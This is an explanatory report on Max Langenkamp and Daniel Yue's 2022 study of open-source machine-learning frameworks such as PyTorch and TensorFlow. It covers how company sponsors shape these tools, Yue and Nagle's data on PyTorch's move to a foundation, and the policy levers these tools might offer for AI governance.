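# Max Langenkamp on open-source machine-learning software as a lever for AI governance

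## The 2022 study and its main claims

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change for free. Nearly everyone who builds an AI system relies on it, and most use the same few programs: PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. In 2022 Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue argued that this machine-learning open-source software, or MLOSS, shapes how the field of AI develops. Langenkamp also proposed it as a lever for AI governance, a point where a government or other body could act to change AI's course.

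Langenkamp was then a master's student at MIT. According to CSET's profile *Max Langenkamp*, earlier posts included a semester as a data analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy internship at the White House science office and work at the chip startup Cerebras. Tim Hwang and Teddy Collins of CSET first suggested the question. Yue was a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, and Yue's curriculum vitae (2024) lists the two as equal contributors to their paper.

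The research produced three texts. Langenkamp's master's thesis, *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, dates from May 2022. In July, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) published a conference paper under the same title. Langenkamp and his MIT supervisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then summarized the work for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good.

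### What a framework does

A framework is a software library in which developers specify and train machine-learning models. For example, a model might predict an apartment's rent from its size using the formula rent = w × size, where w is the only adjustable number, size is in tens of square metres and rent is in hundreds of euros. Training starts from a guess, say w = 2. For an apartment of 30 square metres, the model then predicts 2 × 3 = 6, or 600 euros. If the actual rent is 1,000 euros, the right answer is 10 and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16.

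The derivative of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 = −24. Because it is negative, increasing w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, w rises by 0.24 to 2.24, the prediction rises to 672 euros, and the squared error falls to about 10.8. Training repeats this step over many apartments.

A student can do that derivative by hand, but nobody could do it on paper for a large language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers that feed one another. The developer instead writes the formula for the prediction and the error, and a framework works out the derivatives, updates the numbers and sends the arithmetic to specialized chips.

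This work is tedious and hardly varies from one model to the next, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that such tasks are the first to get standard software. Preparing a dataset takes fewer steps but differs every time, and no single tool had become standard for it. A popular framework also attracts more users, because a newcomer who picks it can find the answer to most errors with one web search.

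Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook released PyTorch in 2016 (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*). In 2016 several other frameworks, including Theano and MXNet, still had large followings. By June 2022, according to the website Papers with Code, PyTorch accounted for 62 percent of the public code that accompanied research papers, TensorFlow for 7 percent and JAX for 1 percent. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought JAX had more momentum than this figure suggested, because the AI laboratory DeepMind had publicly adopted it.

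### The interviews and the three effects

The evidence for the study's central claim is qualitative: interviews with 23 practitioners and case studies of tools and companies. The thesis adds GitHub data on contributions; GitHub is the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Langenkamp and his co-authors used the interviews to identify three effects of MLOSS on the field.

Standardization comes first. It happens when a whole field settles on one technology or technique. The clearest example is how developers write a model. TensorFlow originally made them describe the entire computation as a graph before running it, while PyTorch ran each line as it came, like ordinary Python code. Several interviewees found TensorFlow's approach counterintuitive and said it had driven them to PyTorch. Google adopted PyTorch's style in TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, and the two now feel much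 alike to use. Developers' preference for convenience therefore changed TensorFlow's design, even though its original graphs ran more efficiently.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) cite the conference paper for a similar finding, that open release helped create standards, made tools work together and brought them more users. They expect free pretrained models to do the same and to pre-empt rival standards.

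The second effect is easier experimentation, partly because tools save time. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on to PyTorch, summarizes a model's weights, which saves researchers hours of debugging. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also claim that tools change which ideas occur to people. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a language model whose network takes a different shape for each sentence, following its grammar. This is easier to build in a framework that constructs the network as the code runs than in one that requires the network's structure to be fixed beforehand. They call such designs "previously unimaginable" under the older approach. That overstates the case, since a determined programmer could work around the restriction, though a researcher with a deadline may well drop an idea that needs a week of workarounds.

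MLOSS also creates communities. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell collected several anecdotes of major contributors who started as ordinary users and were later hired by the sponsor, the company that pays for most of a project's development. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, has also spoken publicly about how closely users shaped the tool's early development.

The study's 23 interviews are a good way to learn why people switch tools, since the reasons are seldom visible in the code, but a poor way to learn how common those reasons are. Every interviewee called open-source tools crucial to their work, and every one used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Even if the 23 had been drawn at random from all practitioners, up to about 12 percent of the profession could still work differently, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Because everyone interviewed used the dominant tools, there is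 also no comparison with people who do without them. The account of convergence covers only the West; Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell list China, where Huawei had released its own framework, as a question for further work.

A related case, though it involves a model rather than a framework, offers some numerical support. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that studied BERT or its close relatives. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, or around 3 percent of the conference. Researchers quickly took up something a company had given away, but BERT was also very good, so the count cannot show how much of their interest was due to free access.

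The same difficulty applies to a larger claim. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suspect that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, owes part of its lead over other kinds of AI to its better tools. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They couldn't find answers to most of the Fast Downward errors they looked up through a web search, and had to use the project's own forum. Good tools attract users, companies then hire people with those skills, and more people learn them. On the job site Indeed, they found over 15,000 postings that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning.

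Those job counts would look much the same if deep learning worked better on the problems companies pay to solve. The interviews show that small annoyances led people to switch from TensorFlow to PyTorch, but both are tools for building the same kind of model. Changing a researcher's theory of AI takes much more. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to say how the alternatives would have fared with similar resources, and the feedback loop is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

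### A map in place of a production function

Where does software belong among the other things that drive AI, such as chips and data? One common answer borrows the production function from economics. In its best-known form, the Cobb–Douglas function, output is a product of inputs, each raised to a power. For AI it might read

Y = A × C^α × T^β × D^γ

where Y is progress in AI, C is computing power, T is talent, D is data and A is general efficiency. The exponents give the weight of each input. If α is 0.3, one percent more computing power brings roughly 0.3 percent more progress, however much talent and data there is. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell find a function of this type implied in Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, which lists computing power, talent, data, investment and time among the inputs.

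They object that the formula treats its inputs as independent when several may depend on the same thing, such as software. If a laboratory buys thousands of fast new chips that no framework supports, C goes up in the formula, but nobody can train anything on the chips until someone writes the software.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell prefer a Wardley map, a diagram from business strategy that shows which capabilities depend on which. The mapmaker puts a use case at the top, here "building deep learning models", and places the capabilities it needs below it: frameworks, pretrained models, data and hardware. The things those capabilities depend on go further down. The horizontal position shows how mature a capability is, with the least developed on the left, where they expect the next bottlenecks.

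Their worked chain runs from PyTorch to a compiler called Glow, then to ONNX, then to an Nvidia chip. The rent model can follow it down:

- The developer writes the formula for rent in PyTorch, the framework.
- Glow, the compiler, rearranges the operations so that they run faster on a particular chip, for instance by merging two steps into one.
- ONNX, the intermediate representation, describes the operations in a neutral format that does not belong to any one framework. Osborne and colleagues note that Facebook and Microsoft released it jointly in 2017 so that models could move between frameworks.
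- The Nvidia chip carries out the multiplications.

A break or change at a lower level affects everything built on it, so the map is attractive to someone looking for a lever. It shows where a small intervention might have wide effects.

The map is rough, though. PyTorch can run on an Nvidia chip without passing through Glow or ONNX, so the chain is one route among several. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also cite intermediate representations that depend on frameworks as an example of a shared dependency, but in the chain, frameworks depend on intermediate representations. They say they do not aim to be comprehensive.

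The production function is more useful than they suggest. In some versions, the scarcest input limits output, and such a version would account for the unsupported chips well enough. A production function also yields quantities that can be checked against data. The map locates dependencies, but measuring how much they matter, such as whether a better compiler would speed up AI research by one percent or by fifty, requires other evidence.

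### The estimate of economic value

In his thesis, Langenkamp compares the costs of MLOSS with its economic benefits and finds that the average dollar invested corresponds to at least $100 of value worldwide, or $30 billion in 2022. These figures imply an investment of about $300 million, enough to pay 1,500 engineers $200,000 each. This is an upper limit because $100 is the minimum return per dollar.

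This is a ratio, so "corresponds to" is the right verb. Calling the $30 billion an effect of the software would require knowing what developers would have done without it. Some would have bought commercial tools or written their own, at a cost, and much of the value would have appeared anyway. If the benefits include everything people earn from AI built with PyTorch, the ratio also attributes to PyTorch value that came from the chips, data and engineers. Funders care about the return on the next dollar, and an average is little guide to that, because the first million dollars spent on a framework that everyone needs may be worth far more than the three-hundredth.

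The causation may also run in the other direction. GitHub's *Open source creates value, but how do you measure it?* (2022) warns that studies linking open source with economic growth may be picking up open source as a by-product of growth. Similarly, companies that already profit from AI have money to spend on AI tools, so investment and value would rise together even if the tools added little. GitHub suggests studying natural experiments, such as cases in which developers suddenly lost access to open-source communities. What Langenkamp calls a causal model in the thesis comes from the interviews. It describes how standards, experiments and communities could create value, but does not measure how much they create.

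Ratios of this kind also depend heavily on how their terms are defined. The Decoder reported on a study of open-source software in general that put its "supply value", roughly the cost of writing the code once, at $4.15 billion. The study put its "demand value", roughly what users would pay if each had to replace the code alone, at $8.8 trillion. That ratio is more than 2,000 to one, twenty times the thesis's minimum, and the gap reflects the choice of measure more than the merits of machine-learning code. The $100 figure is good evidence that free tools are cheap relative to the industry that uses them, but weak evidence for what an extra dollar would buy.

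### Whether the subject was neglected

All three texts date from a time when writing on AI governance focused on chips, data and talent. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell say that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had examined in detail how MLOSS in general shapes AI. That is hard to accept without qualification, because *How open-source software shapes AI policy*, a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, covered much of the same ground in 2021, a year before the thesis. It describes how free tools lower the skill needed to use AI and how the default settings of popular software become unofficial standards. It also discusses Google's and Facebook's hold over TensorFlow and PyTorch, and what this means for competition.

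Even earlier, the software researchers Adams and Khomh had found that companies drive the leading machine-learning frameworks and tune them for particular cloud services. They reported this in *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI*, drawing on their 2018 study of the 20 most popular frameworks, which used GitHub data and the professional profiles of top contributors.

Yet Brookings agrees with Langenkamp about the policy debate. It calls open-source software "largely absent" from discussions of AI policy and points out that the European Union's proposed AI regulation, as it then stood, did not address the subject. It adds that international comparisons of AI capacity often leave software out. So policymakers had neglected the subject, though a few researchers had studied it. The 2022 study added testimony from people who use the tools every day and an account of how their choice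 of tool can change what they build.

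## How free software gives its sponsor influence

If a framework's design can steer what researchers build, it matters who decides that design. For the most part, the company that funds the framework does. Osborne and colleagues examined the code histories of three projects up to September 2022, when each still belonged to a single company. Meta's staff had written 84 percent of the commits (batches of code changes) to PyTorch, and Google's staff had written 85 percent of those to TensorFlow. The startup Hugging Face had written 91 percent of those to Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting trained models. Anyone, including these companies' rivals, could use the software for free.

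### Why companies pay for free tools

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell conclude from their interviews and case studies that sponsoring free software gives large companies recruits, "indirect control over the ecosystem" and more value from what they already sell or run.

PyTorch can help Meta recruit because a programmer who has spent years using and repairing it needs little training there. In *Igniting Innovation* (2025), Yue, who is Langenkamp's co-author, and Nagle, an economist at Harvard Business School, suggest that PyTorch's reputation may also let Meta hire good engineers for less, though they concede that evidence for this is scarce.

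Free tools can also raise demand for something the company sells. A cloud provider rents out computers, so it earns more when more people train models. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think that Colab, Google's service for running code on its machines, gained users because TensorFlow was so widely used. They also credit the sharing of PyTorch with improving Meta's own face recognition and image captioning, but give no figures.

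Control is harder to define, as they admit. It includes choosing defaults, such as which chips PyTorch works with, and setting a project's general direction. According to Yue and Nagle, Meta's leaders have named control over the technology's future as a reason for the original investment.

Startups have somewhat different reasons for giving software away. Hugging Face gathered a devoted following by doing so, and became cash-flow positive in 2022 by charging companies for consulting and for training and running models. Not every motive is commercial. Travis Oliphant wrote NumPy, a numerical library that much of the field relies on, as a public service, against the wishes of academic advisers and peers.

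### How a default becomes power

A default takes effect unless someone goes to the trouble of changing it. Suppose PyTorch's developers write and test their code mainly for one company's chips. The software works on those chips, but a laboratory using another brand runs into errors and slow training, so it switches. The favored chip now has more users, who report more bugs and write more add-ons for it, and its advantage grows even though nobody has forbidden the use of other chips.

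PyTorch favored Nvidia. Yue and Nagle note that Nvidia's GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs, were the only ones PyTorch fully supported until March 2021, when it added a trial version of a ready-made package for AMD's GPUs.

Meta did not create Nvidia's lead. 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, that Nvidia's GPUs were already the standard research hardware when Meta developed PyTorch in 2016. PyTorch's default to Nvidia hardware followed the market and then helped Nvidia keep its lead. Nvidia also worked for its position, and its staff made 4,028 commits to PyTorch's code between April 2020 and September 2023, almost four times as many as Intel's. A company can therefore gain influence over a default without owning the project, and PyTorch's default benefited Nvidia more than its sponsor, Meta.

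Some of the bargaining happens in private. A developer who had contributed to PyTorch for a company with its own GPUs told Osborne and colleagues about closed meetings with Meta every two weeks. If a bug in AMD's code slowed down the developer's team, they would press Meta to keep AMD's changes inside AMD's part of the code. The developer also had trouble contributing to other chip makers' proposals because the proposals referred to unpublished products. Companies outside these private discussions can read the code without learning the reasons for it. This account comes from a single interview. Osborne and colleagues sent 350 invitations but interviewed only ten people, none of whom worked for the sponsor of the project they discussed.

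Google's recent conduct is better evidence of how much default software matters. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its developers have long written mainly in JAX. Nvidia's engineers spent years making PyTorch code run fast on Nvidia's chips, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Google wanted to sell TPUs to outside customers, but most of them used PyTorch, so the chips suited them less well than they suited Google.

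Reuters' *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch* (2025) described an effort to close this gap and weaken Nvidia's dominance. In October 2026 Google and Meta released the result, TorchTPU, as open-source software. Simpson's *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026) presents it as a way to run PyTorch natively on Google's chips. The aim, according to Google's *TorchTPU*, is for developers to change one setting to "tpu" and leave the core of the program alone. Meta has its own reason to help because it is also a customer, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon announced a similar tool for its Trainium chips a day before Google. 杨 reports that Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch that separates various features from Nvidia's hardware.

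Google already had two frameworks of its own but still adapted its chips to PyTorch, which began at a rival. That is a strong sign of PyTorch's influence. But TorchTPU also shows that a rich outsider can work around a default when the code is open. TorchTPU came only ten years after PyTorch's release, however, and 杨 cautions that an easier move to other chips does not mean developers will abandon Nvidia.

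### What holds a sponsor back

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that a sponsor cannot easily impose an unpopular change. Their example is Facebook's failed attempt to change the license terms of React, its free library for building web pages.

Hugging Face lost outside help after it changed the license on text-generation-inference, its software for running language models. It replaced a permissive license with a restrictive one without consulting contributors. One of Osborne's interviewees worked at a startup that depended on the old terms. In response, that startup and a handful of other companies forked the software, meaning they copied the code and developed it separately. The startup also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects.

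The right to fork protects users of a small tool better than users of a framework. PyTorch's license lets anyone copy the code, but Meta's staff wrote more than four-fifths of the changes. A rival version would have to replace most of that labor or keep copying Meta's new releases. If it kept copying them, Meta would still set the direction.

Users can also leave, and the most usable tool tends to win. Developers moved to PyTorch despite Google's money and TensorFlow's more efficient design. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare this with the programming language C, which was simpler and less complete than Lisp and became far more popular. Competition discourages a sponsor from making choices that annoy most users, but it is a much weaker check on choices that most of them never notice. Someone with an Nvidia chip, for example, won't notice poor support for AMD's chips.

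### Access, control and hold-up

Yue and Nagle distinguish two kinds of rights that the word "open" tends to blur. Access rights are the freedom to use, copy and change a technology, while control rights are the power to decide how a shared technology develops. Before September 2022, everybody had access rights to PyTorch, but Meta held the control rights.

The difference matters to a company that has to spend money before it knows what the sponsor will do. Suppose a chip maker must invest $10 million to connect its chip to PyTorch, and expects $15 million in extra profit, before that cost, if the connection keeps working. Let p be the probability that the sponsor drops support before the chip maker has earned anything. The expected gain in millions of dollars is

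15 × (1 − p) − 10

which is positive only if p is below one third. If the chip maker puts the risk at 40 percent, it expects to lose $1 million and stays away. The sponsor need not have any hostile plan, because the doubt is enough.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract could solve it in many industries, but open-source contributors seldom sign contracts about a project's future, and in a young field nobody can list the decisions that will come up.

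A company that builds an app with PyTorch has less to fear from the sponsor than a chip maker does. The app developer uses the same commands as every other user, which the sponsor is unlikely to change much, and it can keep using the version it has. The chip maker depends on a specific connection that the sponsor could neglect or remove. So if the sponsor gives up control while access stays the same, chip makers should contribute more and app developers should hardly react.

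### What happened when Meta gave up sole control

In September 2022 Meta announced that PyTorch would move to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined Meta on the new foundation's governing board. PyTorch was already free, so the move didn't change who could use it.

Yue and Nagle collected the records of all 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. About a third worked for Meta. They identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. They treat April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta had begun to recruit a few organizations privately that spring. Their regression results imply these shares of each group contributing code in an average month:

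| Contributors' employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

To avoid mistaking a general rise in interest in AI for an effect of the foundation, Yue and Nagle subtract the change in one group from the change in another, a method called difference-in-differences. The chip makers' share rose by a little over 10 percentage points, while that of other outside companies fell by 1.3. The difference of about 11.5 points is statistically significant.

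TensorFlow provides a further check because it stayed with Google. If the AI boom had simply raised chip makers' interest more than other companies', the same gap should have opened there. It widened by less than 2 points, which leaves nearly 10 specific to PyTorch. The check is imperfect because outside companies were already moving away from TensorFlow, and a chip maker that wanted to profit from the boom had good reason to back the more popular framework. The timing supports Yue and Nagle, though, since most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

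Yue and Nagle put the increase for outside companies as a whole at about 25 percent. Their formula divides by the level after the change; dividing by the earlier level gives about 35 percent. Either way, the lasting part of this overall increase is not statistically significant. The rise among chip makers is much clearer. Yue and Nagle report it as 47 percent, mainly because of the same formula, but the share doubled, which corresponds to an increase from roughly 26 active contributors a month to 53.

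They call the fall in Meta's contributions small in their abstract but say in their introduction that Meta's participation dropped sharply. Both descriptions fit, depending on where the comparison starts. Meta's share rose to 15.8 percent during the transition and then fell by more than a fifth, as many experienced employees left the project around the announcement. It ended up about where it had been in the two years before the transition. If the comparison starts a year later, when Meta was already more active, there is a modest but statistically significant decline relative to contributors with no known company. This doesn't show that the foundation caused Meta to pull back, because Meta chose the timing and may already have planned to spend less.

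Nvidia was the one chip maker in the data that contributed less after the change. Yue and Nagle speculate that it already had plenty of influence and little reason to fear that PyTorch would stop supporting its chips, and that sharing control with competitors may have made its work on PyTorch less rewarding. This explanation fits the hold-up account.

The timing also complicates the hold-up explanation. Chip makers' participation jumped before the public announcement, and it rose most among those without a seat on the first board. Hold-up can explain this only if these companies heard about the plan early, and Yue and Nagle have no record of whom Meta approached. Perhaps some had chips coming to market that year and needed PyTorch to run on them anyway.

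How much control Meta gave up is also debatable. The foundation's board handles business matters, and the original maintainers kept technical leadership. As of July 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes. If the foundation did cause the increase, a partial transfer of power was enough to reassure chip makers.

The study supports the 2022 argument on one important point, that companies behave as though control over a free tool matters, especially where chips are concerned. But Yue and Nagle counted code contributions, so their data cannot show whether Meta ever used its position against another company, or whether a sponsor's decisions change the kind of AI that researchers build.

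### Whether good tools entrench deep learning

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's boldest claim is that deep learning owes part of its lead to its tools. They attribute much of the gap between PyTorch and the planning tool Fast Downward to PyTorch's full-time engineers; users of Fast Downward had to configure it by hand before they could start. In the worst case, they write, such advantages now matter more than the merits of the technology.

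The order of events gives some support to the rival explanation, that deep learning worked better and people then built tools for it. Osborne and colleagues note that Google began work on TensorFlow in 2011 to make neural networks easier to use in its own research and products. Google therefore wanted to use neural networks before either of the two leading frameworks existed. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell themselves list the dominance of deep learning among the forces that lead people to write deep-learning tools. Causation probably runs both ways. A planning tool that suddenly became easy to use, while its underlying method stayed the same, would provide a better test than job postings. If many researchers then adopted it, convenience would explain much of the change.

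Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's 2022 example of a task ill-suited to deep learning is much less convincing now. They chose the work of theorem provers, programs that check every step of a logical argument, which engineers use when they need to be certain that flight software has no bugs. Deep learning did not suit this work, they wrote, because it could not provide formal guarantees.

By 2026 AI systems were writing proofs that such programs accept. An early example was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs checked by the program Lean. Checking flight software also requires an exact statement of what the software should do, but the central task in both cases is to find a chain of steps that the checker will accept. The neural network finds the proof but can't guarantee that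 it is right, so a tool from the older, logic-based tradition confirms it.

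## What policy could do through open tools

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell make their claim about governance in half a sentence, saying they believe that MLOSS "can also serve as a lever for AI governance". They do not say who should use this lever, which tool it would work through or what it should achieve. In the abstract of the thesis, Langenkamp hopes that the work will help policymakers who want to regulate AI, but proposes no measures there.

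The forum summary's short reflection on risk includes two arguments that matter for policy: that a few large firms may be easier to regulate than many small ones, and that developers need cautious norms about what they release.

### Whether concentration makes regulation easier

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expect data tools and computing power to become concentrated in a small number of firms. They write that this "may allow for easier regulation", because governments have regulated monopolies that grew out of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. But they add that it may be much more worrying that these capabilities are developing faster than people's wisdom about controlling them. The argument concerns data tools, many of which they expected to be proprietary, and does not apply to PyTorch. If anything, it implies that regulation is easier where software is not open.

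Langenkamp, as one of five co-authors, returned to the point a year later in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023), which explains why the number of developers matters. When only a few companies can build a model as capable as GPT-4, a regulator can easily identify them and check whether they follow the rules. It can also consult them all; the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 initially covered seven companies. With many small developers spread across the world, checking costs more, and countries have to harmonize their laws or developers can work wherever the rules are loosest.

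The comparison with electricity is weaker. A power company's wires tie it to one territory, and its product hardly changes from decade to decade, so a regulator has time to learn the business and set a price. AI companies replace their products every few months and sell them worldwide. Governments also regulated electricity monopolies largely to prevent overcharging, which is a different problem from preventing misuse by customers.

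The US government's actions in June 2026 provided a rough test of the argument. Two days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards, according to Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Late on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, another new model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

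The complete shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's complaint. The government had to write to only one company, Anthropic, which could comply because it controlled access to the models.

The controls lasted 18 days. The government first lifted them in part and decided which companies could use the models, while OpenAI agreed to let officials screen users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 30 notice that the Commerce Department had lifted the rest. To Cody, the reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, so the episode looks as much like hard bargaining as like a failed control.

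Concentration made it easy for the government to give orders, but the result does not look much like electricity regulation, in which a company can read the rules in advance. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described US policy that month as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In August the administration reportedly completed a scheme for the most advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. In October it was still unclear which models the scheme covered, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

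The same legal tool would probably have failed against a framework such as PyTorch. Moulange and colleagues report that, as of 2023, the Commerce Department's export regulations exempted software that anyone can get on the internet, apart from some encryption and firearms software. Even without the exemption, Meta could not disable the copies of PyTorch already on computers all over the world.

### Firms that influence their regulators

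A government that depends on a few firms may also give their views too much weight. In *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, a primer for policymakers, Ostrowski (2024) argues that companies including Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended that the US government license large models, and Microsoft proposed several tiers of licenses. Ostrowski notes that OpenAI asked for such oversight after building its own model without it.

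A fixed licensing cost takes up a larger share of a small organization's budget. Suppose the tests, audits and lawyers needed for a license cost $2 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 percent of that revenue on the license, while a nonprofit with a $4 million budget would spend half its budget. AEI, a Washington think tank, similarly warns that a licensing regime can protect established companies from new ones.

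Ostrowski's evidence for the motive is weak, since a company that sincerely thought its product dangerous would ask for the same rules. But a license would burden the nonprofit more even if Altman meant what he said.

The June order illustrates a different kind of influence, over what officials know. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon that described how to get past the safeguards on Mythos 5. One large technology company's account of another's product thus set off the government's most forceful intervention, at a time when few outsiders could have checked that account. A plot against a competitor is unlikely, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown, and a person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback.

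Open tools don't remove this influence. Brookings observed in 2021 that Google, IBM and Microsoft were active in the bodies that write technical standards, while open-source developers were largely missing from policy discussions. Brookings also disclosed that it receives money from all three companies and from Amazon and Facebook, though it says donations do not affect its findings.

### Norms about release

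Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's second argument is that open-source communities should adopt cautious norms early. They believe the developers of a high-risk model, such as one that designs deadly viruses, are much more likely to publish it if an influential community ignores safety concerns.

They also expect the risk to grow faster than the number of public models, because a bad actor can combine models that do different things. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n models, so doubling the number of models more than quadruples the number of pairs, as when going from 10 models to 20 raises it from 45 to 190. If a fixed share of pairs is dangerous, the danger more than quadruples too. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, though. Many new models do roughly what older ones already did, so the share of pairs that offer an attacker something new probably falls as models multiply.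 Defenders can also combine models.

Moulange and colleagues make the norm more concrete. Developers would withhold a model's trained parameters until someone had assessed the risks, and journals and conferences could reject papers from those who did not. This gives academics a real reason to comply because they need publications, but it doesn't affect companies or hobbyists who don't need them, and a single release is enough to make a model permanently public.

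### Paying for tools and publishing them

A government can act on the tools themselves by funding them, publishing its own, changing who governs them, or imposing legal requirements on them.

The first proposal is the oldest. In 2021 Brookings urged policymakers to invest in open-source software for ethical AI, which it called "a different lever" from oversight. Its examples include Microsoft's Fairlearn and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, which help developers check whether a model treats some groups worse than others. Brookings argues that many data scientists care about this but their employers give them little time for it, so whether they check at all can depend on having a ready-made tool. At the time, the US government funded such software only as part of early research, so even a successful project would struggle to pay for maintenance, documentation and user support.

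France has tried something similar with a more general tool. Its AI strategy included a €32 million grant for scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning that is also funded by research grants, company sponsorship and small donations. Osborne (2024), in *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, interviewed 25 of the project's maintainers and funders. The grant equals at least a tenth of the worldwide spending on MLOSS that the thesis's figures imply for 2022, so a medium-sized country can afford to be a major sponsor.

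The benefit of government funding is less certain. Osborne lists security, digital sovereignty and national competitiveness among the reasons governments fund open-source software. A better scikit-learn helps all its users, whether or not they are careful. A subsidy for Fairlearn is better targeted, but it mainly reaches developers who already want to check for bias.

Publishing a tool also lets a government choose its design. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in 2024 with Inspect, free software for testing language models. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test on whichever model the tester picks. Because these parts are separate, another laboratory can rerun the test on a different model, or change the scoring and keep the rest. METR, an independent organization that measures what AI models can do, has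 moved its tests from in-house software to Inspect.

Of the real cases, Inspect comes closest to the lever that Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell had in mind. A public body wrote a convenient tool for a tedious, repetitive task, and other people adopted it voluntarily. This gave the institute some influence over how they test models, but no power over whether a company tests a model at all or what the company does when the results are bad.

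Langenkamp has since endorsed a related idea. Moulange and colleagues suggest that governments pay for secure hosting of biological models, and perhaps supply standard sets of tests and software that detects misuse. A small laboratory could then let approved users run a model without giving them copies. They consider this one of their most promising measures, partly because many small laboratories can't afford the hosting.

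### Changing who governs a project

A government could also try to change who makes decisions about the software. The obvious precedent is PyTorch's move to a foundation in 2022, after which chip makers contributed more, but Meta made that move voluntarily. A public authority might make a similar transfer a condition of a grant, or demand it in a competition case. Brookings offered some support for the second option by arguing that competition policy should consider what Google and Facebook gain from dominating deep-learning software.

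Transferring a framework to new owners may not make AI safer. The companies on PyTorch's new board want fair treatment for their chips but have no particular reason to work on safety. New owners also get little real control if the old sponsor still employs the people who understand the code. And an authority that pushed too hard might lead the next company to keep its framework private.

### Legal duties and exemptions

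The law could also impose requirements directly on the tools' developers. The European Union has mostly declined to do so. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention open-source software, but the version adopted in 2024 addresses it in several places.

Under Article 25, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have written agreements with its component suppliers that give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The preamble only encourages them to document their work. So if a company builds its screening system with PyTorch, it must meet the Act's requirements, but this article doesn't require PyTorch's developers to help.

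The Act gives finished systems less relief. Article 2 exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, belong to a prohibited category or are subject to its transparency rules, for example because they talk to people. Article 53 spares developers of open general-purpose models some of the paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

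Ostrowski discusses the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which helps explain why lawmakers might spare the tools. Ostrowski applies it to bank fraud committed with a faked voice or video. The developer of the fakery software would have to predict which of countless fakes will be used for fraud, against a victim nobody has identified yet. The bank only has to confirm that a caller is its customer, which it does anyway. PyTorch's developers are even further from the harm, since they see neither the data people train on nor the finished model.

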